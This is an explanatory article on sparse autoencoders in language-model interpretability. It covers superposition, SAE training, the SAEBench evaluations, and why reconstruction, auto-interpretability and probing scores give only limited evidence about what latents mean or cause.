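# What Benchmarks for Sparse Autoencoders Can and Cannot Show

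## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it hard to tell whether one has worked?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a form of dictionary learning, which describes each item in a dataset as a combination of a few entries from a long fixed list. The technique spread after two 2023 papers applied it to small language models: *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues. It is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's outputs by studying its internals.

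A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation typically has hundreds or thousands of numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron, and the obvious way to interpret an activation would be to find out what each neuron responds to.

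### Neurons and superposition

This mostly fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A monosemantic unit would fire for only one concept.

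*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the explanation that SAEs are based on. A feature is a variable that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French. Suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is the superposition hypothesis. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, the reading along an overlapping direction changes too. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, two overlapping features are seldom active together and the interference stays small.

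To see whether training produces this arrangement, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

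*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an even smaller example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first is on, and −1 means that only the second is on. Reading the features from h fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², which for p = 0.01 is once in 10,000 tokens. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear readout of h captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

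Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. If two features lie exactly along two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks would carry over to real ones. Superposition in large models is still a hypothesis, though a widely shared one.

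### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis holds, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very long list, and the job is to find the list. An SAE learns a candidate for it, the dictionary, in two steps. Write x for the activation. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dz + c.

Here ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each entry of z belongs to one latent. A latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. It then adds its column of D, called its decoder direction, to the reconstruction, scaled by that entry. The dictionary size is the number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token.

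Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, weighted by the constant λ. This sum replaces L0, the number of nonzero entries, which can't guide gradient-based training because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

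Some numbers may help. Let the activation be x = (5, 4), and let the dictionary hold three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Set c to zero, let the encoder's weights equal the decoder directions, and let b be (−3, −4.5, −1.2). Multiplying x by each direction in turn gives 5, 4 and 6.2. Adding b gives 2, −0.5 and 5, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. So the first and third latents fire, two in all, and the decoder returns

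2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4),

which is exact. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

But (5, 4) is also 5 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), so the first and second latents could have reconstructed it just as exactly, again with two latents firing. Their loss would be higher, at 0.9, so training leads to the other pair. If the network had actually built this activation from the first and second directions, the SAE would be wrong about the network despite its perfect reconstruction and lower loss. Having to fit billions of activations with one dictionary narrows the choice a great deal, but the loss doesn't measure how the network produced any of them.

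It therefore helps to distinguish a "latent", which is what the SAE has learned, from a "feature", which is what the model is supposed to represent. The question is whether the two match. The 2023 papers use "feature" for both.

The encoder is a single layer with a ReLU, although slower, iterative methods exist for recovering a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries. Bricken and colleagues worried that those methods might be too strong and would find features that the model itself cannot read. The simpler encoder is close in form to the model's own layers, so it should be about as capable of reading features as they are. Shi and colleagues note that this argument has not yet been tested empirically.

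Dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. A year later Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it is little guide to how many features a model has. Some latents are also dead, meaning that they never fire. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of a dictionary's latents die when they took no steps to prevent it.

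### The main variants

The penalty on z also makes its values slightly too small. In the example, lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but saves 0.005 in penalty, so training lowers it. Much of the later design work is meant to avoid this shrinkage or to control L0 more directly.

- ReLU SAEs are the original design, as above.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest latents on each token and set the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance and makes the penalty unnecessary.
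- BatchTopK SAEs make the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can use more latents than another.
- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of active latents instead of their size.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation alone, which pushes general concepts into the smallest.

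Designers can combine these approaches. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released JumpReLU SAEs, trained with a Matryoshka loss, for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents from that release and gives target L0 ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. Even at an L0 of 150, fewer than one latent in a hundred fires on a typical token.

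A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs) from the block's input, rather than reconstructing its own input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation and not just a state. This makes it easier to trace how a latent in one layer contributes to a latent in a later one, because part of that contribution can be calculated from the transcoders' weights. The result holds for the model itself only to the extent that the transcoders approximate the blocks well.

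### No list of true features

Cunningham and colleagues wanted the dictionary to contain a direction approximately equal to each feature of the network. Nobody can check this for a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's features. Researchers have not even settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first was any function of the input, but that would include an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car". The second was any property that people understand, but that would exclude properties that a model has learned and people have not yet discovered. They leaned towards the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they conceded that this definition was slightly circular.

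What researchers can measure is the loss and its relatives. The usual figure for accuracy is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 0. High explained variance at low L0 sounds like success, and most new designs have argued their case on that trade-off. Gao and colleagues point out where it leads in the limit. An SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation, reconstruct everything perfectly with a single latent firing each time, and reveal no structure at all.

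No real dictionary is that large, but experiments on artificial data suggest that the problem also arises with smaller ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached explained variances of 0.67 to 0.73 but recovered almost none of the directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the version where every feature fired equally often, so the task was not impossible. With a language model, a researcher would have had the reconstruction figures but no way to count the recovered directions.

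Artificial data is also limited, because someone has to decide what the features are like. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds in correlations between features and hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever, and presents the result as a minimum test. A method that fails when the features are directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing shows much less, because a real model's features may differ from the artificial ones.

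In early work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working, but reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Their first idea was to prefer the dictionary that minimised the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data together, but that quantity did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead read latents by hand, counted how many were alive and how often they fired, checked the reconstruction error, and tested on toy models with known answers. Reading by hand could mislead too, since some latents that made no sense at first turned out to be understandable on closer inspection. Fourteen months later, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), announcing a first version of their benchmark suite, still wrote that "we don't know how to measure how good an SAE is".

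### SAEBench

That suite became *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls the de facto standard. Because there is no list of features to check an autoencoder against, *SAEBench* uses eight proxy measures instead.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's skill at predicting the next token survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
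| Automated interpretability | How well a language model, given a written description of a latent, predicts which texts make it fire |
| k-sparse probing | How accurately a simple classifier detects a named concept, such as a profession, from only the k most relevant latents |
| Feature absorption | How far a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, fails to fire where a more specific latent covers for it |
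| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and leave its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether zeroing a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether zeroing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class and spares the others |
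| Unlearning | Whether suppressing certain latents lowers accuracy on questions about dangerous biology but not on unrelated ones |

Karvonen and colleagues also trained more than 200 SAEs for comparison, in seven designs and three dictionary sizes, on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. According to Chanin, the suite has since added a second version of sparse probing, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original five.

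Karvonen and colleagues don't combine the eight scores into one because they argue that any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs between them. They also acknowledge that six of the evaluations, all except loss recovered and automated interpretability, need labelled examples of particular concepts. Because reliable labels exist for only a small part of what a language model encodes, these six test only a fraction of the latents in any dictionary.

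## Which claims are made for these methods, and what would count as evidence for each?

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions that a dictionary must meet to help people interpret a network. First, people must be able to describe when each latent fires, and the description must stay accurate on varied text. Second, they must be able to describe how a change in the latent affects later layers, and this description must be consistent with the first. Third, the latents together must account for a significant portion of what the layer does, which Bricken and colleagues measured through the model's loss.

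Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script illustrates what success looks like for a single latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. When it fires, the model gives Arabic characters a higher probability, and setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The match is imperfect, since only 25% of the tokens are Arabic where the latent is barely active, and it misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix meaning "the", on which another latent fires. They also acknowledge that they picked this latent because a simple program can recognise Arabic script.

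None of the three conditions requires the latents to match features that the model itself has. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are really made of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They also treated practical uses, such as monitoring a network or changing its behaviour, as benefits that would follow from a good dictionary and not as part of what makes it good. With those two added, there are five claims to keep apart:

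- One meaning: each latent fires for a single concept and for nothing unrelated.
- Completeness: the dictionary leaves out nothing that matters to what the layer does.
- Recovery: the latents correspond to the features that the model itself represents.
- Causal faithfulness: the model's output depends on each latent in the way that its interpretation implies.
- Usefulness: the dictionary helps someone do a task better than they could without it.

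### How the claims come apart

If these claims stood or fell together, evidence for one would do for all of them. But each can hold while another fails.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their trained model, which destroys what the model has learned, and then trained an SAE on the shuffled version. Many of the SAE's latents fired on only one token, such as "span" or "file". Each token enters a network as its own vector, and some information about which token is present survives even random layers. So a latent that fires on only one token has a single meaning, but it is not evidence of anything the network has learned to do.

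A layer's own neurons form a complete dictionary. In a layer of 512 neurons, this dictionary has 512 directions and reproduces every activation exactly, so its explained variance is 1 and the model's predictions don't change. But many of those neurons are polysemantic, which is why researchers turned to SAEs.

A direction can also be useful without decomposing anything. For example, researchers can average a model's activations on prompts it refuses, then subtract its average activations on prompts it answers. Adding the resulting vector to new activations can push the model towards refusing, but the vector is only one direction and doesn't account for the rest of the activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that difference-in-means vectors like this one, SAEs and circuits are all used to steer outputs, although researchers evaluate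 the three in quite different ways.

Causal faithfulness is harder to separate from mere control over the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the difference with a toy network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs x by adding twice the second value to the third. The first value carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes the input through to the output.

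The network's hidden values are (1, 0, 1) when it runs on 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it runs on 5. Patching replaces some of a network's internal values with those from another input. Here we patch the run on 1 with values from the run on 5, but replace only the part that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0). The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the first run's values gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

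So the network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, but the third value, which carries the input to the output on every ordinary run, is still 1. The change went entirely through the second value, which no ordinary input changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such a route a hidden pathway. The network's first value shows that recovery doesn't guarantee causal faithfulness. A dictionary that found this value would have found something the network represents, even though changing it doesn't affect the output.

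Makelov and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, where the right answer is the other name. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name a patch removed. Replacing all the hidden values of one feed-forward block instead strengthened the preference by 8%. Patching a single direction in the same block, which they had trained to change the answer, removed 46.7% of the preference. When they dropped the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%.

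Researchers still disagree about how common this is. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the 2023 definition. They attribute the real-world cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating its hidden values makes the "illusory" direction the faithful one. But they argue that such a rotation is less natural in a real model, where it would have to mix separate components.

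Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt. When they trained patching directions on a pronoun task, 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways, at least for the kinds of pathway that show up as unusual activity in single units. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on such activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on a grammar task did, but only when they excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search. Training can evidently find a hidden pathway where one exists, but there is little evidence that ordinary models contain many of them, and none of these experiments used SAE latents.

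The five claims aren't completely independent. A dictionary that recovered every feature and measured each one correctly would also reconstruct activations well. It could still fail to meet the claim about meaning, because a model's features may not match concepts that people have.

### What makes a result count as evidence

A result supports a claim only as far as the result would be less likely if the claim were false. In terms of odds:

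odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the claim is true) / (probability of the result if it is false).

A pass is weak evidence that a dictionary is good if most bad dictionaries pass too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of good dictionaries and 80% of bad ones pass a test. Someone who starts at even odds and sees a pass should now think the dictionary is good with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If only 10% of bad dictionaries passed, that probability would be 90%. Failing the easy test is more informative than passing it, since a failure lowers the probability to 33%. Passing eight easy tests would raise the probability to 72%, which is still less than passing the one hard test would. Even the 72% assumes that the eight tests are independent, which is optimistic for scores computed from one dictionary.

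Researchers usually report how well their method scores, but less often what it would have scored if their claim were false. Finding that out requires a null model, a comparison built so that the claimed property is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using null models. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis identified brain regions as responding to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict to some extent whether a film review was positive from the model's activations on 300 sentences of reviews. The paper lists SAEs among the methods that can yield plausible explanations of random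 networks.

The right baseline depends on the claim. Comparing the trained network with one whose weights are all randomised tests whether a finding reflects anything learned. To test whether certain components matter to a behaviour, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether removing them does more damage than removing random components of the same size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats beating a randomised network as a minimal test, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

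Sometimes the missing comparison only requires another input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons makes the Spanish output masculine. No number of examples from that text can show whether the neuron responds to doctors or to men, because it would fire on the same examples either way. A sentence about a female doctor would distinguish the two. The distinction matters because the model is biased if it infers gender from profession, but not if it reports a stated gender.

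The size of an effect can mislead in the same way. Researchers often take a larger change in the output as stronger evidence that they have isolated a concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it makes the model answer as it would for a different input. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that on the CausalGym benchmark, such directions score a median of two to three times as much as patching the whole activation, so changing part of the activation seems to have more effect than changing all of it.

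They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the output by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it favours parts whose remainder has the opposite effect, whether or not they isolate the concept better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess effect disappeared.

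### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Some evidence is the wrong kind for the claim it is meant to support. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the ladder of causation devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model that refuses some prompts.

Claims about how a model refuses fall into three levels, and evidence for one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. The lowest level is association, where certain activations tend to accompany refusals. An observer can then detect refusal from the layer where those activations occur, but the layer may play no part in producing it. The next level is intervention, where changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A positive result holds for the prompts and changes tested, and doesn't establish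 that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on a new kind of jailbreak. The highest level is counterfactual and concerns what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt when it actually complied.

Joshi and colleagues then compare what researchers would like to conclude from three common methods with what the evidence supports.

| Method | What researchers want to conclude | What the evidence supports |
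|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The latents correspond to a unique set of concepts | This sparse dictionary reconstructs the training activations with low error; others might do as well |
| Automated interpretability | The latent stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when the latent fires on new text; its causal role is untested |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts; the circuit may not be the only one |

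They classify the evidence for SAEs and for automated interpretability as association, and the evidence for circuits as intervention. Association is sometimes enough. The claim that a latent has one meaning is about when the latent fires, so a description that predicts its firing is at least the right kind of evidence. A claim of causal faithfulness needs evidence from an intervention.

The ladder is less useful for claims about recovery. Joshi and colleagues place the uniqueness of a dictionary on the counterfactual rung, which is debatable, because uniqueness isn't a question about what would have happened on a particular prompt. Their other main concept, identifiability, fits better. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every alternative value, or leaves only harmless differences such as the order and scale of the latents. Training an SAE does not by itself make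 its dictionary identifiable, since several sparse dictionaries can reach a similar loss. More data of the same sort may not help either. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, no method can tell from that text alone which latent should stand for which. A researcher would have to find text in which they vary separately, or state and defend an assumption that distinguishes them.

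Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the reported evidence supported. The count depends on how they assigned verbs to rungs. For instance, they treated "encodes" as a word that can carry a counterfactual meaning, which some authors may not have intended. They attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

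### The audit of "validation metric substitution"

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for what they call validation metric substitution, which is using a score, such as faithfulness or monosemanticity, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. For SAEs, they list four assumptions: the dictionary is the model's own rather than one of many alternatives, its latents don't break down into simpler ones, each latent has one meaning, and no causally relevant feature is missing. Work by Leask and colleagues on SAEs of different sizes has challenged at least the second assumption.

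One coder first examined ten papers from four areas of interpretability. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five clearly substituted a metric for the assumptions, including all three papers on SAEs and transcoders, and another three did so partly. The other two, which kept metrics and assumptions separate, were about how such metrics fail.

Two coders then independently reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. They disagreed about substitution often enough that Lin and Liu count 19 papers that substitute if every disagreement is given the milder verdict and 26 if it is given the harsher one. By the lower count, all six SAE papers made the substitution, compared with two of the seven on activation patching.

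These numbers are uncertain, as Lin and Liu largely acknowledge. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the results can't show how common the practice is across the field. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two coders scored 0.43 for substitution and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. When another coder reviewed the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier verdicts was 0.25 and 0.08.

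A bigger problem is that the coders of the 30 papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts hardly ever mention a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was likely even if several of the papers had one. That count adds almost no evidence to the zero out of ten, for which the coder searched the main text. Some of the coding is also harsh. The audit records no falsifiability test for Bricken and colleagues, although they trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights to see whether their latents merely reflected the data.

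The audit is reasonable evidence that prominent SAE papers have not stated the assumptions their causal claims depend on, but not that the claims are wrong, since an unstated assumption can still be true.

### The pragmatic reply

One response is that only the claim of usefulness matters, so most of these claims don't need testing. Lin and Liu consider a version of this response, which holds that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They reply that their demands apply only to papers that use causal language, and that anyone can avoid those demands by describing results more modestly.

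Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is the most prominent statement of the position. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be tested today. It also advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting or training a classifier on activations, and to try more complex ones only after those fail.

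If the only claim is that an SAE helps with a certain task, comparing it with a simple method is a good way to check it. The comparison tests that claim directly without requiring anyone to settle what a feature is, and a useless SAE would be unlikely to outperform the simple method.

Joshi and colleagues object that a proxy is informative only if success on it carries over to the real goal. To show that it will, researchers have to rule out that the method succeeded for reasons specific to the proxy, which again raises the question of what the latents represent. They cite cases where classifiers built on SAE latents failed when the data changed. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected instead that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*,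 a response to both the pragmatic programme and Leo Gao's defence of the more ambitious one, argues that each gets something important right and misses something.

Usefulness can replace the other claims only to the extent that someone can check the result. Researchers can score a classifier for a known kind of harmful prompt against labelled examples, and why it works matters little. But people also hope to use SAEs to find things in a model that nobody has thought to label. With no labels to score against, believing what a latent seems to reveal requires evidence about its meaning or causal role.

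## Does a high interpretability score show that a latent has one meaning?

The usual evidence that a latent has one meaning is a high auto-interpretability score, which means that a written description of the latent accurately predicts when the latent fires. Dictionaries have too many latents for people to examine one by one, so language models write and test the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of describing a million latents at $200.

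Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the language model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a model called the explainer 40 passages in which the latent fires, each 32 tokens long and with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to a model called the judge, together with other passages, and ask where the latent fires.

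Researchers carry out the third step in different ways. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and picks out the ones where the latent fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on those tokens.

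Paulo and colleagues compared the costs of the three, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, and correlated those ratings with the scores.

| Method | What the judge predicts | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Strength of firing on each token | $3,600 or more | 0.60 |
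| Detection | Which passages make the latent fire | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the highlighted tokens are the firing ones | $676 | 0.69 |

Detection and fuzzing can give the same description different scores. Suppose a latent fires on the word "the", but only in legal documents, and the description mentions only the word. The judge can easily tell whether the right token is highlighted, so the fuzzing score is high. But nearly every passage where the latent doesn't fire also contains "the", so the detection score is low.

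The human ratings support using these scores to measure how well a description fits. They are less direct evidence about whether a latent has one meaning, because the raters compared descriptions with passages and did not judge whether a latent's firings belonged together.

### How a latent with two meanings scores 90%

Suppose a detection test has 50 texts in which a latent fires and 50 in which it does not. The latent fires for concept A in 40 texts and for an unrelated concept B in the other 10. The description says only "A", and none of the 50 texts in which the latent does not fire contains A. A perfect judge gets those 50 texts and the 40 A texts right and the 10 B texts wrong, scoring 90 out of 100. Most readers would call that excellent, even though a fifth of the latent's firings have nothing to do with its description.

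Texts where the latent doesn't fire inflate the score, because they count for half of it and are easy to judge. If a share b of the latent's firings falls outside the description, a perfect judge scores 1 − b/2. The score is therefore 90% when b is 20%, and 75% when b is 50%. Accuracy on the firing texts alone would be 80% and 50%, respectively.

A latent with several unrelated meanings can still get a high interpretability score. The test only measures whether the description predicts when the latent fires, and a list of unrelated things can do that. If a latent fires on two unrelated things, A and B, and the explainer writes "A or B", the judge scores 100 out of 100. Similarly, "Academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" is a good description of the polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues found.

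In practice, a high score makes a single meaning more likely, because explainers seem to have trouble listing several meanings for one latent. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored well below SAE latents, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. But a latent with a high score can still have a second meaning that accounts for a minority of its firings.

*SAEBench* uses an even easier version of detection. For each latent, Karvonen and colleagues give the judge 14 texts: the two on which the latent fires most strongly, two more drawn with a preference for strong firing, and ten drawn at random. Most latents fire so rarely that they are usually silent on all ten random texts, so a judge that always answered "silent" would usually score 71%. If each of the four firing texts had a one-in-five chance of being a B text, all four would be A texts 41% of the time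 (0.8⁴). The latent with two meanings would then get a perfect score, and its average score across all draws would be 94%.

### Strong activations and poor descriptions

The one-in-five chance is too high if B makes the latent fire only weakly. Suppose the ten B texts are the ones on which the latent fires most weakly. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples will find A in all of them. If the test also uses only strong examples, B appears in neither step and the latent scores 100%.

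Paulo and colleagues wrote descriptions from either a latent's strongest examples alone or its whole range of firing, then tested both kinds on texts from every tenth of the range. Descriptions based on the strongest examples were concise and better at rejecting texts where the latent did not fire, but their accuracy fell further on weak firings. Tests on strong examples alone would not have shown this drop. Some descriptions based on the whole range were too broad to mean much. One description in their collection begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", and it scored 0.70 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, where guessing gives about 0.5.

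A latent with one meaning can also get a low score. For example, a latent might fire only on units of measurement, but the explainer happens to be shown mostly weights and outputs "grams and kilograms", which covers 20 of the 50 firing texts. With a perfect judge, the latent then scores 70 out of 100, which is 20 points lower than the latent with two meanings.

Some latents have a simple meaning that their inputs don't reveal. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, a pattern that is hard to describe from the preceding text, and its detection score was only 0.6. Passages of 32 tokens also leave out any earlier text that a latent responds to. A low score can therefore result from the explainer, the judge or the length of the passages.

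### k-sparse probing

k-sparse probing avoids descriptions by starting from a concept that people have already labelled. *SAEBench* has 35 such tasks, built from five datasets, which include identifying a person's profession from a biography and the language of a speech. For each task, Karvonen and colleagues average every latent's activation over the tokens of a text. They pick the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it. They then train a simple classifier on those k numbers, using 4,000 texts, and test it on 1,000 more. With k = 1, the accuracy shows how well a single latent separates the two groups.

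A classifier using k entries of the raw activation reached 65%, and all the SAEs tested did much better. This is good evidence that SAE latents correspond to named concepts more closely than the model's own coordinates do.

High accuracy from one latent shows that it tracks the concept within that dataset. It doesn't rule out other meanings, because the researcher chose the texts to test for the concept rather than to cover everything the latent fires on. Suppose a latent fires on both French and chemical formulas. The language task uses speeches from the European Parliament, which contain hardly any chemical formulas, so the latent could still score 100%. An auto-interpretability test includes some texts on which the latent fired, so it would be more likely to contain a formula.

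A high score can also be weaker evidence of a single meaning when the concept is much rarer in ordinary text than in the test. In *SAEBench*, at least a fifth of the texts in each task contain the concept. A latent that fires on 95% of nurses' biographies and 5% of all other texts would score 95% in the probing task. But if only one web page in 10,000 is a nurse's biography, then in a million pages the latent would fire on 95 of the 100 nurses' biographies and on about 50,000 other pages. Only about 0.2% of its firings would be for nurses.

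### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Probing with more than one latent can show that a concept is spread across several. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with a few more specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* with the task of naming a word's first letter, for which the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L".

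They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases on which it fires). They counted a split whenever adding another latent to the classifier raised F1 by more than 0.03. Splitting does little to undermine the claim that a latent has one meaning, since each of the two L latents has a clear meaning.

Feature absorption is a more serious problem. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* describes an absorbed latent as one that appears to track a concept but fails to fire on some examples of it. Chanin and colleagues' main example is a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on the word "short", although the model can spell the word and an ordinary classifier trained on the activations identifies its first letter. Instead, a different latent fires, one that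 responds to variants of "short".

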